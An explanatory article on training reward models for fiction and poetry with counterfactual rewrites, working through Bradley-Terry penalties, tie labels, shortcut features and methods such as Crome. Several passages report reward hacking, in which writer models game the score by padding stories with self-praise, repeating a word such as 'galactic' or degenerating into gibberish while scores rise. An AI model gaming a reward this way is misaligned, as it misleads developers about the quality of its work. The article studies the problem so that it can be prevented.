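# Counterfactual rewrites of stories and poems for training creative-writing rewards

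## How rewards for stories and poems are learned, and the shortcuts they pick up

A counterfactual rewrite is a version of a story or poem that differs from the original in one chosen property, such as vocabulary or length, and in as little else as possible. Developers of language models can use such rewrites to train a reward model, which scores texts. It should give the higher score to whichever of two texts people would prefer, and developers use its scores to improve what other language models write. However, a reward model can come to favour ornate words, length or a fashionable style, because readers' ratings alone do not separate those things from good writing. Counterfactual rewrites address this known weakness.

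Reward models matter more for fiction and verse than for mathematics or programming, where a developer can reward a language model for passing a check that a program runs automatically. No program can check whether a story is good. A developer could write down criteria and have a second language model grade each text against them, but Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that such a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. A reward model that learns from readers' choices can pick up qualities that nobody managed to put into words, but it can also pick up many unintended patterns from those choices.

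### Learning a score from pairs

The training material consists of preference pairs. A preference pair holds two texts for the same prompt: the one that readers preferred (the chosen text) and the other (the rejected text). The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

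Here r(A) is the score of text A, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If story A scores 2.0 and story B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 readers in 100 would pick A. If the scores are equal, the result is 0.5, and the model predicts an even split.

Training compares these predictions with readers' actual choices. The penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if readers chose A and 1.70 if they chose B, because the model gave B a probability of only 0.18. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, which pushes the scores of chosen and rejected texts apart. (A pair of equally good texts needs a different penalty, which the next section gives.) The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding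 ten to every score would change no prediction. The data record which text readers preferred, but not why they preferred it.

Most reward models of this kind are language models with an extra layer that outputs a single number. They are also called sequence-based, discriminative or scalar reward models. The main alternative is a generative reward model, which outputs its judgment as text. Some versions first write out a comparison of the two candidates. For either kind, accuracy is the share of pairs outside the training data on which the model ranks the chosen text above the rejected one, so random guessing would score about 50%.

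One use of a reward model is to pick the best of several drafts. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LitBench* with a reward model for short stories. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, ranked them by score, and showed the top and bottom story for each prompt to 46 crowd-workers. The crowd-workers picked the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time, which is only a little better than chance given that they were comparing the first and last of 64 stories.

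The other use is to train a writer model, a language model meant to produce texts that score highly. In Baldo and colleagues' set-up, the writer model produces 16 texts for a prompt and the reward model scores each one. Training then makes texts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the average is 1.2 and a story scores 2.0, the difference of +0.8 determines how strongly training raises that story's probability. The cycle then repeats with the updated writer model.

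Unlike picking among drafts, training changes what the writer model produces, so the effect of a small quirk in the score can grow with each round. In reward hacking, the writer model raises its score while its writing stays the same or gets worse. The usual sign is that the reward score keeps climbing while an independent measure of quality falls. In one such run, by Baldo and colleagues, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

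### How a shortcut arises

A shortcut is a feature that predicts preference in the training data but is not what makes the text good. For reward models in general, *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity, markers of confidence and template-like phrases as typical shortcuts. Shortcuts arise because features occur together in the texts that people rate. A writer who takes care over a story may also make it longer, use a wider vocabulary and write in a currently popular style, and readers reward all of these features together.

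Suppose a reward model scores a story as a × craft + b × ornament, and in every training pair the chosen story has one more unit of both. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the chosen story the same probability of being preferred in every pair, sigmoid(a + b), so the data can determine only the sum a + b. If that sum is 2, a model that rewards only craft (a = 2, b = 0) fits the data as well as one that rewards only ornament (a = 0, b = 2), and both are equally accurate on new pairs from the same source. The difference shows only when someone uses them to train a writer model, which learns to produce purple prose if it is trained on the ornament reward.

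Real data are less extreme, since some plain stories beat ornate ones, and those pairs help to separate a from b. But such pairs may be few, and readers' votes are noisy. Length is the best-documented shortcut. In general preference datasets, which consist mostly of chat assistants' answers, the chosen answers tend to be longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback greatly amplified a slight skew toward longer answers.

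Such features usually carry some information about quality, so they shouldn't be treated as pure noise. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an example from Bu and colleagues (2025). Two methods of removing the link between length and reward, one of which simply balanced the data, also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Because a story can be too short, a reward model should credit length when the extra words improve the story.

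### Evidence from creative writing

For fiction, the most direct evidence on length comes from LitBench, the dataset behind the crowd-worker test above. Fein and colleagues built it from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in reply to prompts and other users upvote them. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), then paired stories that answered the same prompt. The two upvote counts had to differ by at least 25%, and the story with more upvotes had to be posted later, so that its lead could not be due to more time on the site.

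The chosen story was the longer one in 65.25% of the resulting pairs, so a rule that always picked the longer story would have been right about 65% of the time. Fein and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often, which left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Their best sequence-based reward model reached 78% accuracy on the test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the language models they only prompted to judge.

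They also trained small reward models on less strictly filtered data and tested them on the same balanced pairs. The model trained without the length filter levelled off at 70% accuracy and in most cases strongly favoured the longer story. Choosing by length alone would score about 50% on a balanced test, so this model had clearly learned other signals as well. The length bias persisted even though its training set held 1.03 million pairs, more than twenty times as many as the filtered set. The larger set also seems to have lacked the other quality filters, so length balancing may not explain all of the difference.

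Balancing for length does not remove any other shortcut, and an analysis of LitBench's preferences suggests what some of them are. Fein and colleagues extracted 32 recurring features from the pairs, had a language model describe them, and fitted a linear model that predicted the winner from these features with 61.2% accuracy. Introspective protagonists, self-referential storytelling and witty dialogue counted in a story's favour, and the researchers take such features as a sign that the upvotes encode writing quality. But the feature with the largest coefficient in their published list, sustained first-person narration, counted against a story. First-person narration is not a fault, so a reward model that marks it down has learned either the taste of one forum's users or something that happens to accompany first-person stories there.

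Upvotes are a rough proxy for quality. Fein and colleagues note that they also depend on social dynamics, humour, the hour of posting and the author's reputation. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in the first version of *LitBench*, add that Reddit's users reportedly skew male, educated and middle-aged, so the scores reflect the consensus of those groups. A more serious limit for training a writer model is that the stories were written by people, while the reward model would have to score machine-written text. On five public benchmarks made up largely of machine-written text and edited drafts, the same reward model scored 47.2%, 47.8%, 50.2%, 53.8% and 66.8%, and the first four of these are close to chance.

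Other reward models do no better on creative writing from outside their training data. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark designed to remove the easy cues. Twenty language models answered prompts in 51 categories, from poems and fantasy to advertising copy and product manuals. An automatic screen discarded answers with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear breaches of the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which answer was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the answers did not differ grossly in length. The benchmark contains 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese.

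Four sequence-based reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs, and language models prompted as judges averaged 53.9%. Three generative reward models, which reason before they score, averaged about 65% across English and Chinese. The headline figure of 81.8% is the English score of one of them, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which got 73.3% in Chinese. Another got 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese, about the same as the sequence-based group.

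Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning. Their own data give mixed support, since prompted judges with built-in reasoning had no consistent advantage over the others, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English. On Reddit stories, Fein and colleagues found that a generative reward model that wrote out its reasoning first reached 72%, below the roughly 78% of one that gave its verdict directly. Training data probably explain more of the gap than architecture does. The four sequence-based models on WritingPreferenceBench were used off the shelf, and one of them, AceMath-7B, came from research on mathematical reasoning. Their 52.7% measures how poorly general-purpose rewards carry over to creative writing. LitBench's 78% is evidence that a sequence-based model can learn from stories, at least for stories of the kind it trained on.

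WritingPreferenceBench also controls length less tightly than its description suggests. In English, the chosen texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. A model that favors longer texts would have had an advantage, and part of the 81.8% could come from that. In the results table, the English rows for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a much larger model from another developer, match in every genre but one. This looks like a copying error, and if so, the 52.7% is slightly off. The benchmark provides very little evidence about poetry. Nearly all the poetry scores fit a total of 25 English pairs and 11 Chinese ones, so AceMath-7B's 18.2% on Chinese poems probably means two pairs out of eleven.

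Accuracy on pairs is only a proxy for what happens when a writer model trains on the score. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba compared pair accuracy with training results. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B-Base with a scalar Bradley-Terry reward and another, named Writing-Zero, with a generative reward that writes a critique of two texts and then scores both. On their test set of cultural and creative writing, the scalar reward was more accurate, with 64.7% against 57.5%.

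The writer models ranked in the opposite order. The model trained with the scalar reward wrote responses with an average length of 1,872, of which 417 was self-explanation, meaning passages that praise the text or explain how well it meets the request. For Writing-Zero, trained with the generative reward, the figures were 1,292 and 58. Self-explanation therefore made up more than a fifth of the scalar-reward model's output and less than a twentieth of Writing-Zero's. Some of the scalar-reward model's responses degenerated into gibberish during training, yet it scored 8.87 on the public benchmark WritingBench, compared with 8.29 for Writing-Zero. On the team's own test set, it scored 2.83 and Writing-Zero scored 3.84.

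The effect in the toy calculation also appears here at full scale. A preference for length and self-praise can barely lower a reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs, or even raise it, and still ruin the writer model that trains on it. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the type of reward, because the two runs also used different training algorithms and Jia and colleagues did not test the reward and the algorithm separately. Their data are private and mainly Chinese, and cover text messages and workplace copy as well as literary writing. They give no unit for the lengths. Another scalar reward model produced the scores on their own test set, although they report that it agrees well with human raters. When people compared a second pair of writer models, which had started from an already fine-tuned model, they modestly favored the one with the generative reward, rating it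 better in 28 cases, worse in 18 and equal in 120.

### Counterfactual rewrites

If the problem is that features occur together, one remedy is to create texts in which they don't. A developer chooses a story or poem (the source text) and one property to change (the target feature). A language model usually does the rewriting. If the target feature is vocabulary, the sentence "She put the letter in the drawer and went to feed the dog" might become "She consigned the missive to the drawer and departed to nourish the hound." The events, their order and the number of words stay the same. The original and the rewrite then form a new pair for the reward model.

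In the toy calculation, such a pair has equal craft and differs by one unit of ornament, so the formula gives P = sigmoid(b). If readers would find the two versions equally good, P should be 0.5, so b must be 0. Since a + b = 2, a must be 2. Adding this kind of pair therefore determines both a and b, which no number of ordinary pairs could do alone.

It does so only if the rewrite holds craft constant. Suppose the rewrite lowers the story's craft by half a unit, but nobody notices and the developer still labels the pair a tie. The difference in score is then b − a/2, the tie forces b = a/2, and the solution becomes a = 1.33 and b = 0.67. The reward model still rewards ornament, and a controlled comparison now appears to justify it. The sentence about the dog shows how easily this happens, because the second version is also funnier than the first, which would harm a sad story. Whether "equally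 good" is the right label for the pair is a separate decision.

Counterfactual rewrites are easily confused with counterfactual story rewriting, an older task that concerns plot. In *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019), crd-workers changed the second sentence of a five-sentence story so that the ending no longer fitted, and other workers then adapted the ending. The resulting dataset, TimeTravel, has 16,752 training examples with a new ending. In an example from *DTO* (2026), something that "seemed nice enough" instead "was too rainy", and an ending about sneezing and allergies becomes one about getting soaked. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) teaches language models this skill with reinforcement learning, which is also used to train writer models, so the two literatures are even easier to confuse. Both tasks call for small edits, but counterfactual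 story rewriting changes the events and tests whether the new ending follows from them, whereas a counterfactual rewrite for a reward model should leave the events alone.

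## Choosing the label: is the rewrite worse, or only different?

If a counterfactual rewrite is as good as its source text, the accurate label for the pair is a tie. Some developers mark the rewrite as the rejected text to stop the reward model from favouring ornate words or clichés, but that label is correct only if the rewriting also made the story worse.

A negative is a rewrite marked as rejected. The label assumes readers would prefer the source text, which is true when the rewrite is worse, for example because stock phrases replace the details that made a scene moving.

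Labeling a pair a tie ("equally good") assumes that readers would have no preference on balance. The label suits a change such as moving a story from first to third person when neither voice works better. It still applies if half the readers love the new version and half dislike it, because a difference between two scores cannot distinguish an even split from indifference.

A crossed pair contains a good text with more of the target feature and a weaker text with less of it, and the good text is labeled as chosen. The label requires only that someone can tell which text is better despite the feature. Readers' existing choices include some crossed pairs, such as an ornate story that readers rightly chose over a plain one, so a developer can collect them without rewriting anything.

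### One pair under two labels

The toy reward model from the previous section, with q for quality and v for ornateness, is

r = a·q + b·v

This time, let a = 1 and b = 0.5. A plain source text with q = 1 and v = 0 scores 1.0. Its ornate rewrite, with q = 1 and v = 2, scores 2.0. The Bradley-Terry formula gives sigmoid(1 − 2) = 0.27, so the model predicts that 27% of readers would pick the source text. The two texts are equal in quality, so a model without the bias would predict 50%.

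If the developer labels the rewrite as worse, the penalty for the pair is −log sigmoid(−2b). This penalty keeps shrinking as b falls, even below zero, so it has no minimum at any finite value of b.

A tie needs a penalty that is smallest when the two scores are equal. If d is the difference between the scores, the usual tie loss is

−½ [log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)]

The tie loss is the average of the penalties for the two opposite labels. A developer whose software has no tie loss can get the same effect by entering the pair twice, each time at half weight and with a different text as the chosen one. In the example, d = 2b, so the loss is smallest at b = 0.

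| b | Penalty if the label is "rewrite is worse" | Penalty if the label is a tie | Score of an excellent ornate story (q = 2, v = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.81 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| −0.6 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| −2 | 0.02 | 2.02 | −2.0 |

A mediocre plain story (q = 1, v = 0) scores 1.0 in every row. At b = −0.6, the excellent ornate story scores 0.8 and so ranks below it. This is over-correction, because the reward model has gone from favouring the feature to penalising it, even in texts that the feature improves or does not harm.

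Other training pairs only partly limit how far b falls. If the chosen stories are usually both better and more ornate, those pairs mainly constrain the sum a + b, so training can lower b while raising a. With a = 3.5 and b = −2, the sum is still 1.5, and the excellent ornate story still loses, 3.0 to 3.5. In practice b stops falling at some point, because developers end training after a limited number of steps and some readers did choose ornate stories. But where it stops depends on the training schedule and the mix of data, not on how much readers mind ornate prose.

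Readers' votes on the pair would give a better target. If 60% of readers preferred the source text, the developer could train towards 0.6 instead of 1, and b would settle at −0.20. If 90% did, the target would be 0.9 and b would settle at −1.10.

### When the rewrite is also worse

Now suppose the rewriting also lowers quality by half a unit, so the ornate version has q = 0.5 and v = 2. Readers who care only about quality (a = 1, b = 0) would pick the source text 62% of the time, so "worse" is the right label, but their choices on this pair cannot show why it is worse. The source text leads by 0.5a − 2b, and any weights that make this difference equal 0.5 fit those choices equally well. The readers' own weights do, but so do a = 0 and b = −0.25, which produce a reward model that gives quality no weight and penalizes ornate prose.

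A tie label would be wrong in the other direction and would again leave some of the bias. With a = 1, b would settle at 0.25.

A crossed pair, the excellent ornate story (q = 2, v = 2) and the mediocre plain one (q = 1, v = 0), separates the two weights. The ornate story scores a + 2b higher. Readers who care only about quality would pick it 73% of the time, so a + 2b = 1. The only solution that also satisfies 0.5a − 2b = 0.5 is a = 1 and b = 0.

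Developers often have only the verdicts "better" and "worse", without percentages, but the two pairs still limit b. With a held at 1, their combined penalty is smallest at b = −0.125. A slight bias against ornate prose remains, but the excellent ornate story scores 1.75 and wins comfortably.

Crossed pairs also limit the damage from a false negative, where the rewrite was as good as its source. One such negative and one crossed pair together give b = −0.25 instead of letting b fall without limit. But with ten such negatives for every crossed pair, the best value of b is about −1.2, and the excellent ornate story loses again.

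### What tie pairs do to the weights

The theory of tie pairs comes from work on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO computes scores from the language model's own probabilities, and the penalty has the same form as in the Bradley-Terry case. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO when scores are weighted sums of features, as in the example here, and score differences are small enough to approximate the sigmoid with a straight line.

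Their equations show where a weight like b = 0.5 can come from. Take 200 ordinary pairs in which the two stories always differ by one unit of quality and one unit of ornateness. The chosen story is the better one in 155 pairs and the more ornate one in 135, and in 120 pairs the better story is also the more ornate one. Training then settles where

200a + 40b = 220
40a + 200b = 140

The 200s count the pairs. The 40 is the 120 pairs in which quality and ornateness go together minus the 80 in which they don't. The right-hand sides are twice the chosen stories' net lead in quality (155 − 45) and in ornateness (135 − 65). The solution is a = 1 and b = 0.5. (The scores are too large for the straight-line approximation to be accurate, but they show the mechanism.)

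Doubling the data doubles every number in both equations, so neither weight changes. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that adding comparisons from the same source does not remove a model's reliance on a spurious feature. Tie pairs do reduce that reliance. If we add 100 tie pairs that each differ by two units in ornateness and not at all in quality, each pair adds 2² = 4 to the coefficient of b in the second equation, which rises from 200 to 600. Nothing else in the equations changes, and the solution becomes a = 1.07 and b = 0.16.

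Balancing can itself introduce a bias. If the more ornate story won only half the time, the second right-hand side of the same equations would be zero, but the 40s would remain as long as ornate stories still tended to be better. The solution would then be b = −0.23, a penalty on ornateness. Similarly, if LitBench's longer stories tended to be better, its length balancing could by itself have produced a mild bias against length.

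A tie label depends on what Moya and colleagues call the invariance assumption, that people's preferences stay the same when the spurious feature changes and the features that matter stay fixed. This is easy to accept for emojis in a safety answer, but harder in fiction, where readers judge ornament, rhythm and length, and a change of vocabulary can change the narrator. The paper calls a feature spurious if it should not determine how the model behaves in use, even if it can sway the people who label the data, so the definition is partly a matter of choice. A tie label can therefore be a claim that readers have no preference, or a developer's decision that their preference should not count. In the second case, the developer should expect the reward model to become slightly less accurate at predicting readers' real choices.

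The judgment of the person who labels the ties limits what a model can learn from them. In a LessWrong discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, participants agreed that if careful inspection is the best available judgment of quality, tie pairs cannot take a model beyond it and can only reduce the model's reliance on what looks good at a quick glance. If an editor and a casual reader both overrate lyrical prose, ties approved by the editor will preserve that bias.

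Some models of paired comparison give a tie its own probability instead of treating it as half a win for each side. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, A beats B with probability sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) − α), B beats A with the same formula but the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With α = 1.61, two texts with equal scores tie two times in three. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built this model and a similar one by Davidson into DPO. They could then add labelled ties in translation and summarisation without the loss of performance that the same pairs caused in ordinary DPO. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that, for generated video, a plain Bradley-Terry reward model often gives tied pairs sizeable score differences, while a version with ties keeps those differences near zero. The half-and-half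 loss is simpler and also pushes the two texts in a counterfactual pair towards equal scores. The models with a separate tie probability make more sense when human raters could choose "no preference" and often did.

### Which ties are worth having

A tie changes the model only when the two scores differ. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) derives how strongly a tie pushes on the scores. In the notation used here, the slope of the tie loss is ½ tanh(d/2), which is zero when the scores are equal, grows with small differences and levels off for large ones. The paper also shows that a tie can increase the overall reliance on spurious features. When several such features vary together, reducing the difference on one pair may shift weight onto a feature that matters more elsewhere.

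Their practical rule is to score all candidate ties with a model trained on the ordinary pairs and keep those with the largest score differences. They tested it by fine-tuning a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on two tasks. In the first, the model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating mattered, while seven other fields, such as the age of the building, were correlated with the better hotel in training and with the worse one in the test. The model got 92.1% right with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In the second task, the safer of two answers usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. The model got 68.4% right with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

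A program can delete an emoji without changing the words around it, so these ties were accurate by construction. Rewriting a story can change its quality, which makes it risky to select the pairs with the largest score differences. If a reward model scores a rewrite far below its source text, the model may be biased against the new style, or the rewrite may really be worse. Selecting by score difference would collect both cases and label them all as ties. The paper leaves open how to build reliable ties. For stories, a developer would need to check quality before selecting by score difference, and check the selected pairs most strictly.

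### Crome: changing quality on purpose

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) present a method called Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Crome has a language model change features that are supposed to matter, so "better" and "worse" are the right labels. It gets its tie pairs without further rewriting.

The procedure starts from UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs of chat answers. For each prompt, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy or completeness. It then rewrites the rejected answer to improve one attribute at a time and the chosen answer to weaken one at a time, changing as little else as possible. The procedure labels each improved version as better than its original and each weakened version as worse.

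These rewrites have side effects. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer, and the reward model could learn to reward the length. Crome therefore attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question. In a published example, two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, appear under a question about two standards for serial cables. Both answers are useless there, so the label is a tie, and the reward model should learn to ignore their remaining differences.

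Next comes a filter. As Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) explain in the first version of the paper, a baseline reward model scores each new pair, and the pair stays only if the prediction is more than 0.2 away from the label. A tie counts as 0.5, so the running example with its 27% would just pass. The filter saves computation, but like the selection of ties by score difference, it tends to keep pairs with wrong labels. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original. Training minimises the ordinary preference penalty plus the tie loss, with equal weight. (The formula as printed has a stray minus sign in front of the tie term. Taken literally it would drive tied scores apart, though the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

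The comparison below uses reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers written for other prompts to the training data, without targeting particular attributes. A "pairwise" model reads both answers together and picks one. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and reWordBench reuses its questions with changes that should not affect the meaning, such as paraphrases or odd punctuation.

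| Accuracy, % | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, Bradley-Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Its Chat part, Bradley-Terry | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Its Chat-Hard part, Bradley-Terry | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| reWordBench, pairwise | 60.0 | 64.7 | 73.1 |
| RewardBench pairs whose correct answer is shorter by at least 20 tokens, pairwise | 65.3 | 68.6 | 83.1 |

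Most of the gain comes from safety and reasoning. The chat results are more relevant to stories, and there the Bradley-Terry version of Crome did slightly worse than RRM. On a newer benchmark, RewardBench 2, it led overall but fell behind both rivals on mathematics and on following precise instructions. None of these tests covers fiction or verse.

Crome also gave better results when each reward model's rankings of answers were used to train a chat model with DPO. The model trained on Crome's rankings won 59.9% of comparisons on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, compared with 56.2% for RRM and 52.4% for the ordinary reward model. Its answers were also slightly shorter on average.

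The length result in the last row of the table is impressive, but it cannot reveal over-correction. The shorter answer is always correct in that subset, so a reward model that always preferred brevity would score 100%. The hotel and emoji tests have the same limitation because they reverse the correlation from training. A test for over-correction needs crossed pairs, in which the better text is longer or more ornate.

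In one of Crome's control runs, Srivastava and colleagues repeated the augmentation but replaced the quality attributes with five that usually don't matter (emojis, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice). Accuracy on RewardBench fell markedly. This control resembles training on false negatives, since it labels changes of style as changes of quality.

Quality and style are also harder to separate than the method suggests. The paper gives length and formatting as typical spurious features, but in its worked example, a request for a table about global warming, the language model includes format and conciseness among the quality attributes. Both are reasonable there, because the user asked for a table. With stories, the language model would have to decide for every prompt which attributes count as quality. If it lists vivid imagery as a quality and then rewrites a story to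 improve it, the "better" version will probably also be more ornate, and the pair will raise b.

### A premise that neither story addresses

Srivastava and colleagues chose unrelated questions over rewrites for their tie pairs because a paraphrase meant to change only the style may also change the content, while an unrelated question requires no editing. They also tested paraphrases, and rejected answers rewritten to match the content of the chosen ones. All the versions with tie pairs beat the one without. Unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, but in the first version of the paper the content-matched rewrites did best on reWordBench, which tests robustness more directly.

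A developer can fairly label two chat answers as equally good after pairing both with an unrelated question, because someone who asked about cables gets nothing from an answer about a comedy, however well written. The same label fits fiction less well. If a developer placed a moving story and a dull one, both about a lighthouse keeper, under a prompt about a robbery on the Moon, most readers would still prefer the moving one. Poems depend even less on a prompt, and many have none.

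In the linear example, suppose the reward model does not detect the mismatch and scores the stories as before. A tie between an excellent ornate story (q = 2, v = 2) and a mediocre plain one (q = 1, v = 0) requires a + 2b = 0. A tie between an excellent plain story (q = 2, v = 0) and a mediocre ornate one (q = 1, v = 2) requires a − 2b = 0. Both hold only if a = b = 0, so the ties would remove the reward for quality along with the reward for ornateness.

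If the reward model does detect the mismatch, the result may be no better. It could learn the rule r = m(a·q + b·v), where m is 1 for a story that fits its premise and 0 for one that doesn't. This rule gives both stories in every such tie a reward of 0, whatever a and b are, so the bias b can stay at 0.5 for stories that fit. Crome's results suggest that in chat some of the learned indifference carries over to answers that fit their questions. There is no particular reason to expect the same for stories, where a loose connection to the premise is common and often welcome.

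So an unrelated premise is a poor substitute for a checked tie between a source text and its rewrite under their own prompt, but it can be used to teach relevance. If a story must follow its brief, as in a commission or a themed competition, a developer can label a story that fits the premise as better than one that ignores it. Other pairs can then address ornateness.

### The case for plain negatives

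So far we have assumed that the reward model should match readers' preferences across all kinds of stories. A developer may care more about how the score affects a writer model trained on it. Writer models exaggerate the features that a reward favours, such as self-praise in the *Writing-Zero* experiment. If a writer model's prose is already far too ornate, labelling a more ornate rewrite as worse gives the model an incentive to write more plainly, while labelling it a tie only removes the incentive to become more ornate.

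A second argument doesn't require a false label. The linear example gives ornateness the same value everywhere, but readers may like some ornament and tire of more. If their enjoyment peaks at v = 1, adding ornament improves a bare story but spoils a lush one. "Worse" may then be the accurate label when the source text is already as ornate as what writer models produce, while the same rewriting instruction applied to a plain source text calls for a tie or even "better". The same caution applies to work on length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that earlier methods of removing length bias typically either assumed a linear relation between length and reward or did not describe its form.

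The curve also affects ties, because a tie between v = 0 and v = 2 makes the reward equal at those two points but still allows a bonus or a penalty at v = 1. A developer who suspects a curve needs rewrites at several strengths, each with its own label.

The weakness of plain negatives is that they still penalize ornament after the prose is plain enough. At b = −0.6, a writer model gains 1.2 points by removing two units of ornament, but only 1.0 by turning a mediocre story into an excellent one. It would probably strip its prose first, since cutting adjectives is easier than inventing a better plot. The prose would go from too ornate to too plain, and the reward model would again score the excess highly.

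If a feature is easy to measure, like length, a developer who wants to penalize it can keep the tie label and subtract a separate penalty from the score, for example r − c·v, where r is the score and v is the measured feature. The developer can then see the penalty's strength, c, and reduce it once the writer model's habits have changed. Purple prose and tired imagery are harder for a program to count, so negatives are more tempting for those features. The safest negatives are rewrites that readers found worse, made from source texts that resemble the writer model's own output. They also need enough crossed pairs alongside them that a good ornate story still scores higher than a weak plain one.

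## Rewriting stories: vocabulary, length, clichés and style

All these labels assume that the developer knows how a rewrite differs from its source text. This is hard to ensure because language models change many features of a text even when nobody asks them to. For *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 first-person accounts of real events, each under three prompts: "Please rewrite the following story.", a request to improve the story while preserving its meaning, and a request to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

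Each of the 13 measures of style moved in the same direction for all three models, whether they were asked to improve the story or simply to rewrite it. Words became longer, vocabulary more varied and punctuation more elaborate, while function words (such as "the" and "of") and first-person pronouns became rarer. The narration also became more distant, with fewer words for events and more looking back. Asking the models to keep the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but did not reverse them. It reduced additions, such as dramatic phrasing, more than losses, such as missing contractions.

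A check on meaning would have missed most of this, because the rewrites averaged between 0.84 and 0.90 in similarity to their originals, while random pairs of texts scored 0.22. The accounts were not fiction. None of the prompts named particular features to keep, so a more detailed instruction may work better.

### The procedure

The source texts should include plain and ornate stories, short and long ones, and good and weak examples of each. Some should be stories that need their ornateness or length, such as one whose pompous narrator is the joke, or one whose slow middle makes the ending matter. These are easy to forget, but crossed pairs require them. Ornate source texts are also needed because, if every source text is plain and every ornate text is a rewrite, the reward model cannot separate ornateness from the rewriting model's other habits.

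The instruction has two parts. One names the change, and the other lists what must stay. The list can be nearly the same for all four features:

> Keep every event, in the same order. Keep each speaker's words exactly. Keep the narrator, the tense and the point of view, and report only what this narrator could see, hear or know. Keep all names, numbers, places and objects. Keep contractions, and keep "I" and "my" where they occur. Leave a sentence alone if you cannot change it within these rules. Return only the story.

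The line about contractions and pronouns is there because van Nuenen found that models tend to remove them. For a poem, the list would also have to include metre and rhyme, which makes the task much harder.

The instruction should also specify how much of the target feature to add or remove. If it only says "make it more ornate", the model chooses the amount, and models overshoot. The Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest invites people to write the worst possible opening sentence for a novel. *Dark & Stormy* (2025) reports that language models imitating the entries exaggerated simile, metaphor and onomatopoeia even more than the entrants, who were overdoing it on purpose.

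A number works better, and the developer can set it by measuring the feature in the writer model's own stories and in good published ones. If the writer model uses six stock phrases per 1,000 words and the published stories use one, rewrites with five or six train the reward model on a difference that occurs in the stories it will score, while rewrites with fifty would only train it to recognize parody.

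Next, the developer generates a small batch, perhaps twenty rewrites, and compares each with its source text, sentence by sentence. Any change outside the target feature is a leak. If the same leak keeps appearing, the developer adds a line forbidding it to the instruction and tries again on fresh source texts. Turning down the model's randomness is no substitute, since van Nuenen measured nearly the same pattern of changes at every setting he tried. It is worth generating thousands of pairs and running formal acceptance tests on them only once the developer finds no leaks in a batch.

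The four rewrites below all start from this passage of 50 words:

> Dad came home after ten. He put his boots by the stove and sat down with his coat still on. Mum asked about the boat. He looked at his hands. "Sold," he said. I had saved him half my cake. I took it upstairs and ate it in the dark.

The narrator is a child who reports what people do and never says what anyone feels. Each rewrite is the kind a short instruction tends to produce before anyone revises it. Bold type marks the leaks.

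### Vocabulary

The instruction could be: "Replace twelve ordinary words outside the dialogue with rarer words of the same meaning. Add no adjectives or adverbs."

> Dad returned home after ten. He deposited his boots by the stove and sat down with his overcoat still on. Mum enquired about the vessel. He **contemplated** his hands. "Sold," he **murmured**. I had reserved him half my **gateau**. I **conveyed** it upstairs and **consumed** it in the gloom.

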